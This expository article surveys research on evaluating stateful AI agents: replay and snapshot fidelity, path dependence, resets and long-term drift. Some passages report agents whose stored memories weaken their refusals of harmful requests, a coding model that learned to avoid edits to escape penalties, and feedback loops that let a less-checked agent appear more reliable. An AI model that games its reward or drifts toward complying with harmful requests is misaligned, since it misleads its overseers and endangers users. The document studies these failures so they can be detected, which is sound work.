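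These drops are much larger than the 9 points in the invented case, but Li and colleagues chose workspaces in which an earlier attempt had failed, so the drops don't show the average gap in service. The state was also in the files around the agent, not in a variable the agent carried. The warning about rankings still applies, because a buyer who compares agents on fresh-start scores may pick the one that does worse in use.

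### Replaying failed runs in AppWorld

A tester may want to repeat a particular run, for example to find out why it failed. Replay executes the recorded actions again without asking the model for new ones, which removes the model's randomness from the comparison. If a replay still departs from the record, the cause must be the environment or state that the replay failed to restore. Replay is also a logging technique, with its own requirements for what a scaffold records.

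Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, tried to repeat tests in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps for messages, email, music and payments that an agent operates by writing code. Of 147 recorded runs of an agent based on a 2024 version of GPT-4o, 71 had failed. Liu and Lu replayed each failed run twice under each of two procedures, for a total of 284 attempts.

The procedures differed in how they treated the random-number generator. Such a generator produces a fixed sequence of numbers from a starting value called a seed, so the next number depends on how far along the sequence the program has got. Under the declared settings, Liu and Lu set the seed once per run. Under the other procedure they also reset the generator to the same seed before every recorded step. A replay counted as a match only if the printed text, the changes to the databases and the benchmark's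 verdict (including how many of its tests passed) agreed with the record both times. They then repeated the count with looser requirements:

| What had to match the record | Matches under declared settings, out of 71 | Matches with the generator reset before each step, out of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| Text, database changes and verdict | 42 | 68 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 | 70 |
| Verdict only | 70 | 70 |

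The gap between the procedures shrinks from 26 runs to 4 and then to none. One run was too slow to finish, so its final state is unknown. Most of the original gap came from text about when a login would expire. This text caused 25 replays under the declared settings to stop early, and when Liu and Lu let the rest of the recorded code run, 24 of them reached the recorded final state. All 41 runs with at most one login matched under both procedures. Of the 30 runs with more logins, only one matched under the declared settings, compared with 27 with the resets.

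The text differences could still matter, because a live model, unlike recorded code, reads the text on the screen and might act differently in response.

In the four remaining cases, the text and the verdict matched but the databases did not. Liu and Lu checked the tables and found different rows in the phone app, including different password-reset codes. A tester who compared only verdicts would have accepted all four replays as perfect.

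Liu and Lu's most instructive test used a run of 65 steps and 1,365 app calls that had passed every check. The database rows also matched between the two procedures. Liu and Lu then gave both copies the same further instruction, to send a password-reset code to a certain address. Both copies returned the same success message but wrote different rows to their databases. Setting both generators to the same seed just before the call removed the difference in both repetitions. The copies had differed all along in the position of their generators, which none of the checks covered.

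Either reset code would have worked, so this difference is harmless, but a further test on the same run showed a real effect. The run had created 20 different login credentials under the declared settings, but had created the same one repeatedly with the resets. Liu and Lu added a short program that logged out with the current credential and then tried to add a playlist with the first credential the run had printed. This worked under the declared settings but failed with the resets, because logging out had cancelled that credential. AppWorld kept its list of cancelled credentials in working memory, outside the databases that the replay check compared.

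A difference in a mood or confidence value could go unnoticed in the same way. Suppose two replays of the refund agent end with confidence at 0.55 and 0.6175, and the tester compares only the replies and payments. These will match until somebody asks for a large refund.

Liu and Lu don't claim to know how often this happens in practice. They used one old version of AppWorld, old runs from one line of models, and no new model calls. Both follow-up tests used a single run, which they chose because it was informative. Twelve cases from a separate tool-use benchmark showed no discrepancy. None of the hidden state in these replays described the agent's mood, confidence or workload.

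### When saved copies agree and are still wrong

A tester might avoid replay by saving a snapshot, a copy of the agent's state at one moment, and restarting from it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested snapshots of 24 states in an environment where tools fail at random, using a fixed script in place of the model. They restored five copies of each snapshot and confirmed that the copies were identical with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the saved data.

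The five copies agreed with one another in all 24 states. But they differed from the continuation of the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshot had not recorded the position of the random number generator, so every copy started from the same wrong position. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the position, all the differences vanished. A repeatability check that only compared the copies with each other would have missed this error.

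However, the final grade was the same in every condition. No model was used, so nobody knows whether such differences would change a real agent's decisions.

Leaving out a larger piece of state can ruin a test. In *Returning to Development States* (2026), a repair task depended on both code and a database. New agents that started from only the saved code changes failed all five attempts, while agents that started from a full machine snapshot succeeded in four of five.

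### Setting the state on purpose

All these failures involve state that somebody forgot to save or compare. A named number in the scaffold is hard to forget, and a tester can also set it to any value. This is the best argument for explicit variables, and the invented load case shows how much it is worth. A tester who can set load by hand runs 500 tasks at low load and 500 at high load, then weights the results 70 to 30. The sampling error is

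√((0.7² × 0.09 + 0.3² × 0.24) / 500) ≈ 0.011

or about 1.1 points, around the correct value of 81%. That takes 1,000 tasks, where testing agents as they came from service took more than 53,000.

The saving depends on the tester knowing how often each state occurs in service, which requires a log of the variable. If high load in fact applied to 40% of tasks, the true success rate would be 78%. The value set by hand must also have the same effect as the real condition. Writing "queue: 40 jobs" into the prompt may reproduce what the model reads, but it won't reproduce a nearly full context window or updates delayed by a busy system.

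Stored notes have no such dial, but a tester can freeze them or switch them off. Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticSTS*, built a testbed around this idea. Their agent plays Slay the Spire 2, a card game with random draws in which one run takes hundreds of decisions. The scaffold builds a new prompt for most decisions from five separate layers, which hold instructions, the legal actions, the rules of the game, summaries of past games, and strategy guides. It doesn't add the transcript of earlier decisions. For the main comparison, Cheng and colleagues stopped the agent from writing to its memory between games and identified the frozen memory by a hash, so that every game in a condition began with the same stored material. They played ten games per condition:

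| Condition | Games won, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Reduced prompt, no summaries or guides | 3 |
| Full prompt, no summaries or guides | 4 |
| Full prompt with hand-written guides | 6 |
| Full prompt with guides filled in from templates | 6 |
| Full prompt with hand-written guides and summaries | 6 |

The layers make it possible to test which kind of memory helps, which is hard to do with an agent that keeps one growing transcript. But ten games per condition give only weak evidence. Cheng and colleagues report a p-value of about 0.37 for 3 wins against 6, so a gap at least this large would appear in more than a third of such experiments if the conditions were equally good. Those two conditions also have different prompts, so the fairer comparison is 4 wins against 6, for which the same test gives a p-value of about 0.66. Detecting a true difference between 30% and 60% with 80% probability would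 take about 40 games per condition, and a typical game lasts 80 minutes.

Cheng and colleagues call the result directional. They also note that the main games cover one playable character in a single game, and that the testbed has no matching condition in which the same agent accumulates its full transcript. Without that condition, nobody can say whether the layered design leads to better play or steadier results than the usual one. Freezing the memory made the starting conditions the same but left the variation from the cards and the model, so the tester still has to run many games.

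The effect of a stored state may also depend on the model that reads it. Cheng and colleagues gave memory from games played by Google's Gemini to two other models, with five games per condition. One model's average score rose from 14.6 to 26.9, while the other's fell from 41.3 to 33.8, and neither won a game. The numbers are rough with so few games, but they fit the crowd simulation, where the effect of mood also depended on the model. A tester would therefore be unwise to reuse results after a change of model.

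A tester who sets a variable by hand may create a state that never occurs in service. The refund agent's confidence falls to 0.55 because something went wrong, and its notes may describe what. A copy with confidence set to 0.55 and empty notes would lack that description. Complete snapshots from service avoid this problem. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) describes a system that saves the full state of a conversation just before the simulated user replies, then restarts from that point with different replies. The paper describes the restored turns as exact. Given Pakhomov and Nijkamp's result, a tester would want the restored turns measured against the original run.

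Repeating a test also requires deciding what two runs must have in common to count as the same. Identical text is a poor standard because a rounding error can easily change a word. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, argue that only differences that affect later steps matter, and that the people in charge should decide before the run which properties those are. Their proposal concerns process design and has no experiment behind it, but it suits agents with carried state well if the stored values are among those properties.

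For example, suppose the refund agent correctly tells a customer the opening hours in two separate runs, but in one of them a tool times out and the scaffold records a failure. If confidence was 0.60 beforehand, it is now 0.51 in that run and 0.66 in the other. The customer gets the same answer both times, but the agent will treat the next customer, who asks for a large refund, differently in the two runs.

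## Does the order of past events matter, and can the agent be reset?

In the last example, a chance timeout left one copy of the refund agent with a confidence of 0.51 and the other with 0.66. How much this matters depends on how long the difference lasts and whether an operator who notices it can restore the agent's earlier state.

### Order matters, but in a simple average the effect fades

An agent is path-dependent when its present behaviour depends on which events came before, or on their order. A moving average is path-dependent by design, because the latest event always weighs more than earlier ones. Starting from 0 with a = 0.5, the same two signals lead to opposite moods:

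+1, then −1: 0 → 0.5 → −0.25

−1, then +1: 0 → −0.5 → +0.25

For any weight a, swapping two neighbouring signals changes the result by a² times the difference between them. At a = 0.15, swapping a success and a failure changes confidence by only 0.0225, but that can determine whether a large refund is sent to a human. The refund agent's threshold for this is 0.60. If its confidence starts at 0.64, a success followed by a failure takes it to 0.59, while a failure followed by a success takes it to 0.61.

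The effect doesn't last, though. If two copies of an agent start with different values and then receive the same signals, each update adds the same amount to both and multiplies the gap by (1 − a). At a = 0.15, the gap after 20 steps is 0.85²⁰, or 3.9% of its original size. The copies at 0.51 and 0.66 would then be less than 0.006 apart. A tester who doesn't know an agent's starting confidence can therefore run 20 tasks, record the results, and calculate the current value to within 0.04.

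This only works if both copies receive the same signals. They may not receive the same signals in deployment, because the value affects what the agent does. The copy with low confidence passes large refunds to staff, so it handles a different mix of tasks and has different successes and failures.

### What keeps the past from fading

A threshold can latch, which means that crossing it causes a change that remains after the value recovers. Suppose the refund agent's scaffold removes the payment tool when confidence drops below 0.40 and returns it only after a supervisor signs off. One copy starts at 0.45 and another at 0.75, and both fail their next task, which lowers their confidence to 0.38 and 0.64. After 20 more tasks with identical results, their confidence differs by about 0.01, but only the second copy can pay refunds. An engineer who compared only the confidence values would wrongly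 conclude that the copies had converged.

The effects of irreversible actions also last. If the agent pays a refund because its confidence was too high, the money is still gone after the confidence value comes back down.

The agent may also write records while its state is altered. After a morning of poor results, it might note that a certain customer's claims always need a photograph. The confidence value recovers within a few dozen tasks, but the note stays in the store until someone deletes it, and the scaffold may retrieve it a year later.

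### Order effects in agents that keep notes

Experiments on order have mostly used agents with written memory. In *PATH-Bench*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define such an agent's performance as path-dependent if its expected score on a test task changes with the content and order of the tasks it did earlier. In a preliminary test, they gave four agents the same 50 tasks in two different orders. One agent had the best average score of the four in the first order and the worst in the second.

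Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, tested the effect of task order on a larger scale with WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on simulated websites. In the usual order, an agent that stored lessons from past tasks solved 1.5 percentage points more of them than the same agent without memory, which could easily be chance (p = 0.23). When the tasks were shuffled, the agent with memory did 4.5 points worse than the one without. The usual order tends to start with easier tasks, so the agent's early lessons came mostly from successes, but a real agent's customers don't arrive in order of difficulty.

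One of the lessons came from a chance event. The benchmark's map website sometimes failed to load, and the agent then estimated distances with the Haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a sphere. Its estimates were occasionally close enough to count as correct, so the agent stored the method as a strategy. The earlier it stored the strategy, the more often it used it on later tasks. Giving the memory-writing step clearer information about the tasks and the website recovered 31% of the loss from shuffling, and Ye and colleagues could not account for the rest.

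Order can also affect results more than the model's randomness does. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) reports results for ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, in which task order contributed a standard deviation of 1.8 and the model's sampling contributed 1.1. A tester who repeats the same sequence many times measures only the sampling variation. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) kept the tasks, settings and random seeds fixed and reversed the order of five learning episodes, after which a different method ranked first. With so few episodes, this is weak evidence about which method is better, but it shows that a small reordering can change a ranking.

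Written memory can also behave like a moving average over short stretches. Yang and colleagues tested eight agents on a coding task three times, giving them five other tasks between one test and the next. When the first five tasks were unhelpful and the next five were helpful, seven of the eight agents had recovered by the last test. In the opposite order, five of the eight lost part of what they had gained. The most recent experience counted most, even though the older notes could still be in the store. All eight agents ran on the same model, and five tasks is a short history.

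### A mood with momentum

A simple moving average moves straight towards each new signal. Subaharan wanted moods that resist sudden reversals, and so gave the stored value a velocity, as if it had mass. With m for the mood, v for its velocity and s for the new signal, the update rule is

vₜ₊₁ = μvₜ + (1 − μ)(sₜ − mₜ)

mₜ₊₁ = mₜ + vₜ₊₁

The inertia μ lies between 0 and 1. At μ = 0.95, the mood keeps 95% of its previous velocity and adds 5% of the distance to the new signal, so the mood can keep falling for several turns after the conversation turns friendly.

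How long such a mood remembers a disturbance follows from the equations. The velocity is just the last change in m, so the two lines combine into one:

mₜ₊₁ = 2μmₜ − μmₜ₋₁ + (1 − μ)sₜ

If two copies receive the same signals, the last term cancels, and the gap d between them obeys dₜ₊₁ = 2μdₜ − μdₜ₋₁. Substituting dₜ = rᵗ gives r² − 2μr + μ = 0. For μ between 0 and 1, this equation has two complex roots whose product is μ, so each has size √μ. The gap swings back and forth, and the swings shrink by a factor of √μ per turn.

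That gives a half-life of 6.2 turns at μ = 0.8 and 27 turns at μ = 0.95. Someone who mistook the second setting for a moving average that keeps 95% of its old value each turn would expect 13.5 turns, half the true figure. The mood also swings as it decays, completing a cycle in about 14 turns at μ = 0.8. Two copies can therefore have the same mood at one moment but different velocities, so their moods then diverge. A log or a reset has to include the velocity as well as the mood.

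### Subaharan's experiment

Subaharan ran a scripted 25-turn philosophical conversation in which the user became hostile at turn 6 and conciliatory at turn 14. The word-list analyser scored the tone of each turn. Subaharan tested four versions of the agent five times each, with a different sampling seed every time. The stateless agent calculated its mood afresh at every turn. The first-order agent kept its mood between turns but had no inertia, and the other two had inertia of 0.8 and 0.95.

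Subaharan counted an agent as recovered if its valence rose above zero after reaching its lowest point. Subaharan measured hysteresis, a change that remains wholly or partly after its cause has gone, as the area between the falling part of the valence curve and the part after the lowest point. The half-lives in the last column come from the derivation above, not from the experiment.

| Condition | Hysteresis | Runs that recovered | Half-life of a disturbance |
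|---|---|---|---|
| Stateless | 0 | 0 of 5 | None, since nothing carries over |
| First-order, μ = 0 | 4.36 | 5 of 5 | Gone after one turn |
| Inertia μ = 0.8 | 6.85 | 5 of 5 | 6.2 turns |
| Inertia μ = 0.95 | 21.19 | 0 of 5 | 27 turns |

The failure to recover at 0.95 is expected from the equations, because the half-life is longer than the whole dialogue and the friendly phase lasted only 12 turns. If the signal stays constant, the value eventually settles on it at any inertia below 1, so the mood was not necessarily stuck for good. Subaharan allows that a longer conversation might have brought recovery.

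The hysteresis scores are harder to interpret. The stateless agent's score is zero "by construction", as Subaharan writes, so it isn't a measurement. The first-order agent's rule reduces to mₜ₊₁ = sₜ, so it stores only the last turn's signal, yet it scores 4.36, almost two-thirds of the score at μ = 0.8. The score seems to depend on the shape of the conversation as well as on memory. If the tone worsens slowly and improves quickly, the two parts of the curve enclose an area even if the agent remembers only the last turn. The rise from 4.36 to 21.19 still fits the longer half-lives, but no single score shows how much an agent remembers.

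The difference between the stateless and first-order agents is also puzzling. Both moods are simply the tone signal, in one case a turn late, but valence stayed near zero in the stateless agent and dipped in the first-order one. The mood text in the prompt could explain this by making the replies more negative, which the analyser would then pick up. If so, the dip is evidence that the stored mood affected the model's wording. But the scores hardly varied between runs, which is odd if replies that were free to differ had much influence on the mood.

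The low variation also means the five runs are effectively repeated measurements of one conversation. The model was small, with 7 billion parameters compressed to 4-bit precision. The experiment measured tone, and the agent had no tools and made no decisions, so the results don't show whether a lingering bad mood would change how an agent handles a refund request.

Subaharan points out that a given dialogue always produces the same moods in the agent, which is more useful to an overseer. An auditor with the transcript can therefore find the turn that lowered the mood and calculate what the mood would have been if two exchanges had come in the other order.

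### Does capability come back when the cause goes away?

A stricter test of hysteresis changes a setting, changes it back, and compares the agent at the same setting before and after. Wu and Huang (2026), in *CrystalMem*, did this with the storage limit on an agent's memory. They lowered the limit in steps to 25%, raised it in steps to 100%, and measured the agent's performance at each stage. An agent that performed the same at each limit in both directions would score zero on their measure, which would be evidence against hysteresis.

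With four existing methods for managing memory, agents did not fully recover when their memory allowance was fully restored. They performed at 71–89% of their earlier level across seven test environments and five random seeds. Agents using the method that deleted the least recently used notes lost the most. Wu and Huang's own system, which keeps a condensed trace of each note and later rebuilds the note from it, recovered to 98% of the earlier level.

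They also prove a lower bound for any method that either keeps a note whole or deletes it:

expected loss ≥ Σ uₑ(1 − pₑ)

The sum runs over the deleted notes, where uₑ is how much note e improves the agent's performance and pₑ is an upper limit on the chance that the agent comes across the same information again. A note worth half a point, with at most a 10% chance of turning up again, adds 0.45 points to the loss. Choosing more carefully which notes to delete makes the sum smaller but can't bring it to zero as long as some deleted note was useful. So an operator who turns a setting back restores the setting but not the notes the agent deleted in the meantime.

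### Restoring a self-description

Restoring one part of an agent can also fail if changes to that part have already spread to others. Tallam divides a self-modifying agent into five layers: the model's original training, the later training that shapes its conduct, its written self-description, its memory, and any changes to its weights during deployment. Editing the self-description changes what the agent chooses to remember, and those memories may later become training data. Tallam calls this a ratchet because correcting the visible layer achieves less the longer a reviewer waits.

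To show which layers need the most attention, Tallam gives each a "governance load":

load = rate of change × effect on other layers × (1 − reversibility) / (observability + 0.05)

The self-description changes fastest but scores only 0.02, because a reviewer can easily read it and change it back. Memory scores 0.61 and weights 0.90. These scores are illustrative, as are the observability ratings that go into them.

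Tallam tested the ratchet with GPT-4.1-mini. The agent's original self-description told it to be careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with one that told it to be concise and decisive, then sent messages from a user who wanted speed. In one message, the user asked the agent to remember that momentum mattered more to the team than completeness. The agent decided whether to store these exchanges. Finally, Tallam restored the original description but left the memory in place.

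In each condition the agent advised on five risky situations, such as an odd-looking payment request that fell just below the limit for review. A second model, GPT-4.1, scored how strongly the answers showed the decisive style, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 2.0 for the original agent, 7.0 after the edit, and 5.4 after the restoration. The share of the shift that remained was therefore

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

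An overseer who read the restored description would have expected a careful agent and would have got a fairly hasty one.

The result shows that stored notes can outweigh a self-description, but the experiment has no condition that tests whether the edit shaped those notes. The user explicitly asked for speed, so an agent that had kept its careful description throughout might have stored the same notes and also scored 5.4. Some people would call that following the user's wishes. The edit alone already produced a score of 7.0, the top of the scale, so the memory could not raise it further. The 68% figure has limited support because it comes from five tasks, with one model as the agent and another as the judge. The judge also saw the description that was active at the time, which may have influenced its scores.

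Tallam's second pilot used two models, ten tasks and no judge. The memory held 50 neutral technical questions and answers, and Tallam measured how far the replies moved from those of the original agent. With GPT-4o-mini, the distance in meaning was 0.153 after the agent's description was edited and 0.149 after the original description was restored with the memory in place. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it was 0.130 and then 0.145. Restoring the description therefore did little to bring the replies back to the baseline. However, the memory had nothing to do with decisiveness, and any 50 extra items in the prompt might shift the replies that much. Tallam accepts that the pilot can't separate this from a lasting effect of the memory.

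A planned follow-up would restore the description and also clear the memory. Tallam points out that the model would then receive the same input, byte for byte, as at the start. Any remaining differences would come only from sampling and rounding. Resetting everything the scaffold feeds to the model therefore works for an agent with fixed weights, but it is difficult to make the reset complete.

### What a reset has to cover

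A single number is easy to correct when the update rule is a moving average. Suppose the accounts department discovers that the refund agent's failure five tasks ago was a success. That signal now has a weight of 0.15 × 0.85⁵, so the operator adds 0.067 to the confidence value and leaves everything else the agent has learned intact. Resetting the value to its starting point would also discard valid information. Even the exact correction assumes that the five later results would have been the same, but they might have differed if the low value sent some cases to staff.

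The correction also doesn't change any records the agent wrote in the meantime. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) describes how a deleted preference can remain in a summary, or the old version of a corrected tool result in a cached output. In its tests of memory systems that don't trace such copies, between 92.4% and 99.7% of the actions after a correction still depended on the invalid information. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) concludes that an operator has to recover all the derived records that can be found, including cached plans and rules, as well as the original. But deleting every record affected by the bad one would go too far. The repair method in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) keeps a derived record if other trusted evidence is enough to support it.

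An operator who can't trace the copies can restore a complete snapshot from before the trouble began. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), the snapshot has to include the files and processes the agent works on, the current prompt, the session history, the long-term memory, and the cache on the server that runs the model. This cache saves time by storing intermediate calculations for text the server has already processed. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit of seven families of open-weight models in which calculations left over from an abandoned branch changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the abandoned text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly where a server keeps a session open across the reset. The snapshot must also include the random number generator's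 position, as the snapshot tests by Pakhomov and Nijkamp showed.

Restoring even a perfect snapshot resets only the agent, not the effects of its actions on the outside world. Ding and colleagues distinguish restoring a stored fact from undoing an outside effect, such as a payment, which no internal mechanism can repair. Few systems support either. Suppose the refund agent pays a customer at ten o'clock and the operator then restores a snapshot from nine. The customer still has the money, but the agent has no record of the payment and may well pay again if the customer's message arrives a second time.

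*Planarian* (Guo, Chen et al., 2026) describes a system that tries to restore local and remote state together. It takes snapshots of local files and running processes, and for each supported change to a remote service it records a compensating action that would undo it. For a database, it saves the original values of the rows the agent alters. Recovering from errors this way added about 3% to running time. But it depends on the remote service offering an operation that reverses the change, and some changes can't be reversed, such as an email that a customer has already read.

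Guo and colleagues also had to decide what information to give the agent after a reset. If the old history stays in the prompt, it describes effects that no longer exist and may mislead the model. If the scaffold removes it, the agent may repeat its mistake. Their system adds a description of the restored state to the prompt, along with the outcomes of earlier attempts. The refund agent would then have its confidence and notes from nine o'clock plus an account of what went wrong at ten, a combination nobody has tested.

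## Does an agent in long service remain the one that was tested?

Operators rarely reset an agent that seems to be working, so its state keeps changing for as long as it is in service. Drift is gradual change in an agent's state or behaviour that nobody decided on. The refund agent's confidence affects its actions, its actions affect its results, and the results update its confidence. This loop can keep the confidence value away from its starting point for a long time, or permanently, whereas in a plain moving average the effect of any one event soon fades.

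### How feedback slows recovery

To include the loop in the moving average, let the expected signal depend on the stored value:

sₜ = c + g · mₜ

Here c is the part of the results that doesn't depend on the variable, and g is the strength of the feedback. At g = 0.9, raising confidence by 0.10 raises the next expected signal by 0.09. Substituting this into the update rule gives

mₜ₊₁ = (1 − a(1 − g)) · mₜ + a · c

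A disturbance now fades at the rate a(1 − g) instead of a. If g is below 1, the value settles at c/(1 − g), so a lasting change in c has a final effect 1/(1 − g) times as large. For a = 0.15:

| Feedback g | Effective rate | Half-life of a disturbance, in steps | Final effect of a lasting 0.01 rise in c |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.30 | 1.9 | 0.005 |
| 0 | 0.15 | 4.3 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 8.9 | 0.02 |
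| 0.9 | 0.015 | 46 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.0015 | 462 | 1.00, the whole scale |
| 1 | 0 | Never fades | Grows until the value hits a limit |

Disturbances grow when g is above 1. At g = 1.1, the gap between two copies doubles about every 47 steps until one of them reaches the end of the scale. An auditor who found a = 0.15 in the code would expect a half-life of 4.3 steps in all of these cases, because g depends on the agent's surroundings and is not in the code.

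Strong feedback also amplifies the effects of chance. Suppose the agent's success rate is 0.07 + 0.9m, where m is its confidence, and averages 70%. This feedback raises the standard deviation of confidence from 0.13 to 0.31, so two identical copies in identical jobs could easily have confidence levels of 0.4 and 0.9.

A loop helps when g is negative. For example, an agent that takes on harder tasks when its confidence is high will fail more often, which brings its confidence back down faster.

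### When confident agents get fewer checks

Suppose the shop decides that staff should check a share 1 − m of the refund agent's decisions, so they check everything at confidence 0, 40% of decisions at 0.6, and nothing at 1. The agent is right 70% of the time. When staff find an error, the scaffold records a failure. When nobody checks, the error passes as a success. The expected signal is then

1 − 0.3(1 − m) = 0.7 + 0.3m

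Here g is only 0.3, and the half-life rises modestly, from 4.3 tasks to 6.2. But confidence settles at 0.7/(1 − 0.3) = 1. If it starts at 0.70, which matches the agent's actual accuracy, its expected value after 20 tasks is 0.97. Staff then check about 3% of decisions, although the agent still gets 30% of all decisions wrong.

The value settles at 1 whatever the true error rate e, because the expected signal is (1 − e) + e·m. A worse agent just takes longer to get there. Customer complaints help somewhat, but even if half of the unchecked errors come to light, confidence settles at 0.82, still well above 0.70.

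An overseer can estimate g from a log of the variable. In the feedback equation, the average change per step falls linearly as the value rises, with slope −a(1 − g). If the slope in the log is −0.105 and a is 0.15, then g is 0.3. But the overseer can't tell from the log whether the resting point is wrong, because an excellent agent's log would also contain high, steady confidence that recovers quickly from the occasional failure.

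To tell the two apart, somebody has to check decisions chosen at random. If the scaffold updated confidence only from those checks, the signal would no longer depend on the value, and g would be zero. Confidence would also adjust more slowly: with one decision in 20 checked, a half-life of 4.3 updates takes about 85 tasks.

### Does drift settle or accelerate?

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) fitted the same kind of line to real models in conversations of about ten turns. At each turn, they measured how far a model's next-token probabilities were from those of GPT-4.1, the reference model. For three open-weight models, the distance fluctuated around a level instead of growing, and large distances tended to shrink. Reminding the models of the user's goal during the conversation lowered that level. For one Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the estimated level fell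 from 20.4 to 17.6.

This is evidence for a g below 1, at least within a conversation. It is weak evidence about months of service, because ten turns are too few to reveal a half-life of 46 steps and the models carried nothing from one conversation to the next. Measurement noise can also produce a downward slope, since a lower reading tends to follow an unusually high one.

The most alarming figures come from *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026), which simulated 847 office workflows in which several agents cooperate. It scored them with a stability index that combines 12 measures, including the similarity of answers, the choice of tools and how often humans step in. The first 20 interactions of each workflow were the baseline. The index fell below 0.85 after a median of 73 interactions (interquartile range 52 to 114). The decline accelerated from 0.08 points per 50 interactions at the start to 0.19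 between interactions 300 and 400, as it would in a loop with g above 1. Task success was 87.3% in stable workflows and 50.6% in those that had drifted.

These numbers come from a simulation, not from deployed agents. Rath modelled the behavioural characteristics of GPT-4 and Claude models and took the correct answers from the simulation's own parameters, so the speed of the drift reflects what the simulation assumed. The median of 73 interactions is therefore not a measured basis for deciding how often to retest an agent. It also uses a looser cut-off than the paper's formal rule, which requires three successive windows below 0.75. Human interventions tripled in the drifted workflows, partly because the index used to sort the workflows already counts interventions.

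### How a stored error comes back

Agents that keep notes have a loop of their own, and here researchers have run experiments. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, gave agents ten rounds of practice on simulated household tasks, online shopping and school science experiments. Each round had 50 practice tasks, after which the researchers froze the memory and tested the agent on separate tasks. They used three open-weight models, which makes nine combinations of model and benchmark, and ran each three times. The agents differed in what they kept between tasks:

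| What the agent kept | Average success on test tasks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| Rules that the model had inferred from past tasks | 49.0% |
| Both records and rules | 49.3% |
| Records of past tasks and their outcomes | 53.5% |
| Records only, with rules written for the current task and then discarded | 59.9% |

Despite the paper's title, agents with any kind of memory did better on average than agents with none. Adding stored rules to the records made agents worse. In the most direct comparison, agents could write rules in both conditions, and the only difference was whether they kept them. On household tasks, agents running on Llama-4-Scout succeeded 54.7% of the time when they discarded the rules and 26.7% when they kept them, slightly below the 29.3% for the agent with no memory. With the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next, agents succeeded 96.0% of the time when they discarded the rules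 and 92.7% when they kept them.

Wang and colleagues attribute the damage to what they call error reproduction. Suppose the refund agent infers from two lucky cases that claims for damaged parcels need no photograph. It stops asking for photographs, and its records fill up with claims it paid without them. If an operator finds and deletes the rule, the agent sees the same pattern the next time it looks for lessons in its records and writes the rule again. To stop the cycle, the operator would have to deal with the records as well.

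The evidence for this cycle is weaker than the evidence that stored rules lower success. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as harmful if agents that retrieved it succeeded at least 5 percentage points less often than agents that didn't. In most of the six settings they examined, new rules were more likely to be flagged if they came from records made under a flagged rule, by as much as 55 percentage points. The researchers don't treat this as proof of cause. Agents may retrieve certain rules on harder tasks, which would cause both old and new rules to be flagged. The totals also don't include the group sizes needed to judge how much of the difference is due to chance.

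In a separate test on 30 tasks, deliberately wrong rules lowered the success rate only from 23% to 20%, or about one task, while good rules raised it to 40%. Having GPT-5.5 vet each new rule before storage raised the success rate on the shopping benchmark from 38.7% to 46.0%, but adding the vetted rules to the agent that normally discards them lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%.

### Better results, weaker refusals

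An operator will probably notice if an agent's success rate falls, but an agent that becomes less safe while getting better at its job is harder to catch. *MemGuard* (2026) follows agents through long streams of tasks without resetting their memory. It finds that agents with ReasoningBank, which stores strategies distilled from earlier tasks, gradually overtake agents with no memory.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested the same memory system for safety. The models' weights stayed fixed, and the agents built their memories only from harmless tasks. The share of harmful web requests that the agent carried out rose from 37% to 51% with GPT-4o and from 17% to 22% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, the shares were 38% and 17%, so longer prompts alone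 don't explain the rise. With a second memory system, the share rose for all seven models on all three safety tests.

Zhao and colleagues attribute this to what the memories contain. Records of harmless tasks describe how to complete a task but rarely when to refuse one. Retrieving more of these records at a time made agents less safe, even though each was harmless on its own. In tests after every 20 steps, the harmful share rose early and then levelled off, but did not return to its starting level in any model. In longer runs of more than 800 steps, it kept rising. Storing examples of refusals kept the share down but also made the agents refuse more harmless requests.

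*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports a larger change in one coding agent, where the success rate of harmful instructions rose from 0.6% to 20.6% after memory accumulated. These results come from benchmark experiments on models that newer ones have overtaken. Still, a team that tracked only completed tasks would have seen the agent improve while its refusals weakened.

### Drift in real deployments

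The clearest published case of drift in a deployed system involves changed weights. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the coding tool Cursor trains its Composer model on users' reactions, releasing a new version as often as every five hours after automated tests. Composer learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit looked risky, because it incurred no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits began to fall, and because of a quirk in the reward, the decline would not have stopped on its own. The team noticed it by monitoring edits over time, and changed the reward. The model's behaviour had affected its reward, which changed its weights and therefore its later behaviour.

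Little evidence exists on deployed agents whose weights stay fixed. *Memory as Infrastructure* (2026) draws on months of work by a coding agent on a single codebase. The agent sometimes kept a plan but lost the reasons for it, or proposed work that already existed. Its notes could also go out of date without causing an error message. The paper observes that earlier research studied memory decay on benchmarks and that records from actual operation were missing. *ContextEcho* (Ding et al., 2026) examines long coding sessions and finds that a drifted persona could help an agent continue its work with tools, but in plain chat led it to break formatting rules and give longer answers. Testing only one of these modes would therefore be misleading.

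Tools for detecting drift have developed faster than the data on real use over time. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) presents a detector for agents in production but tests it on synthetic prompts. It does not yet include a study of real use over time, partly because the detector's users are mostly its developers.

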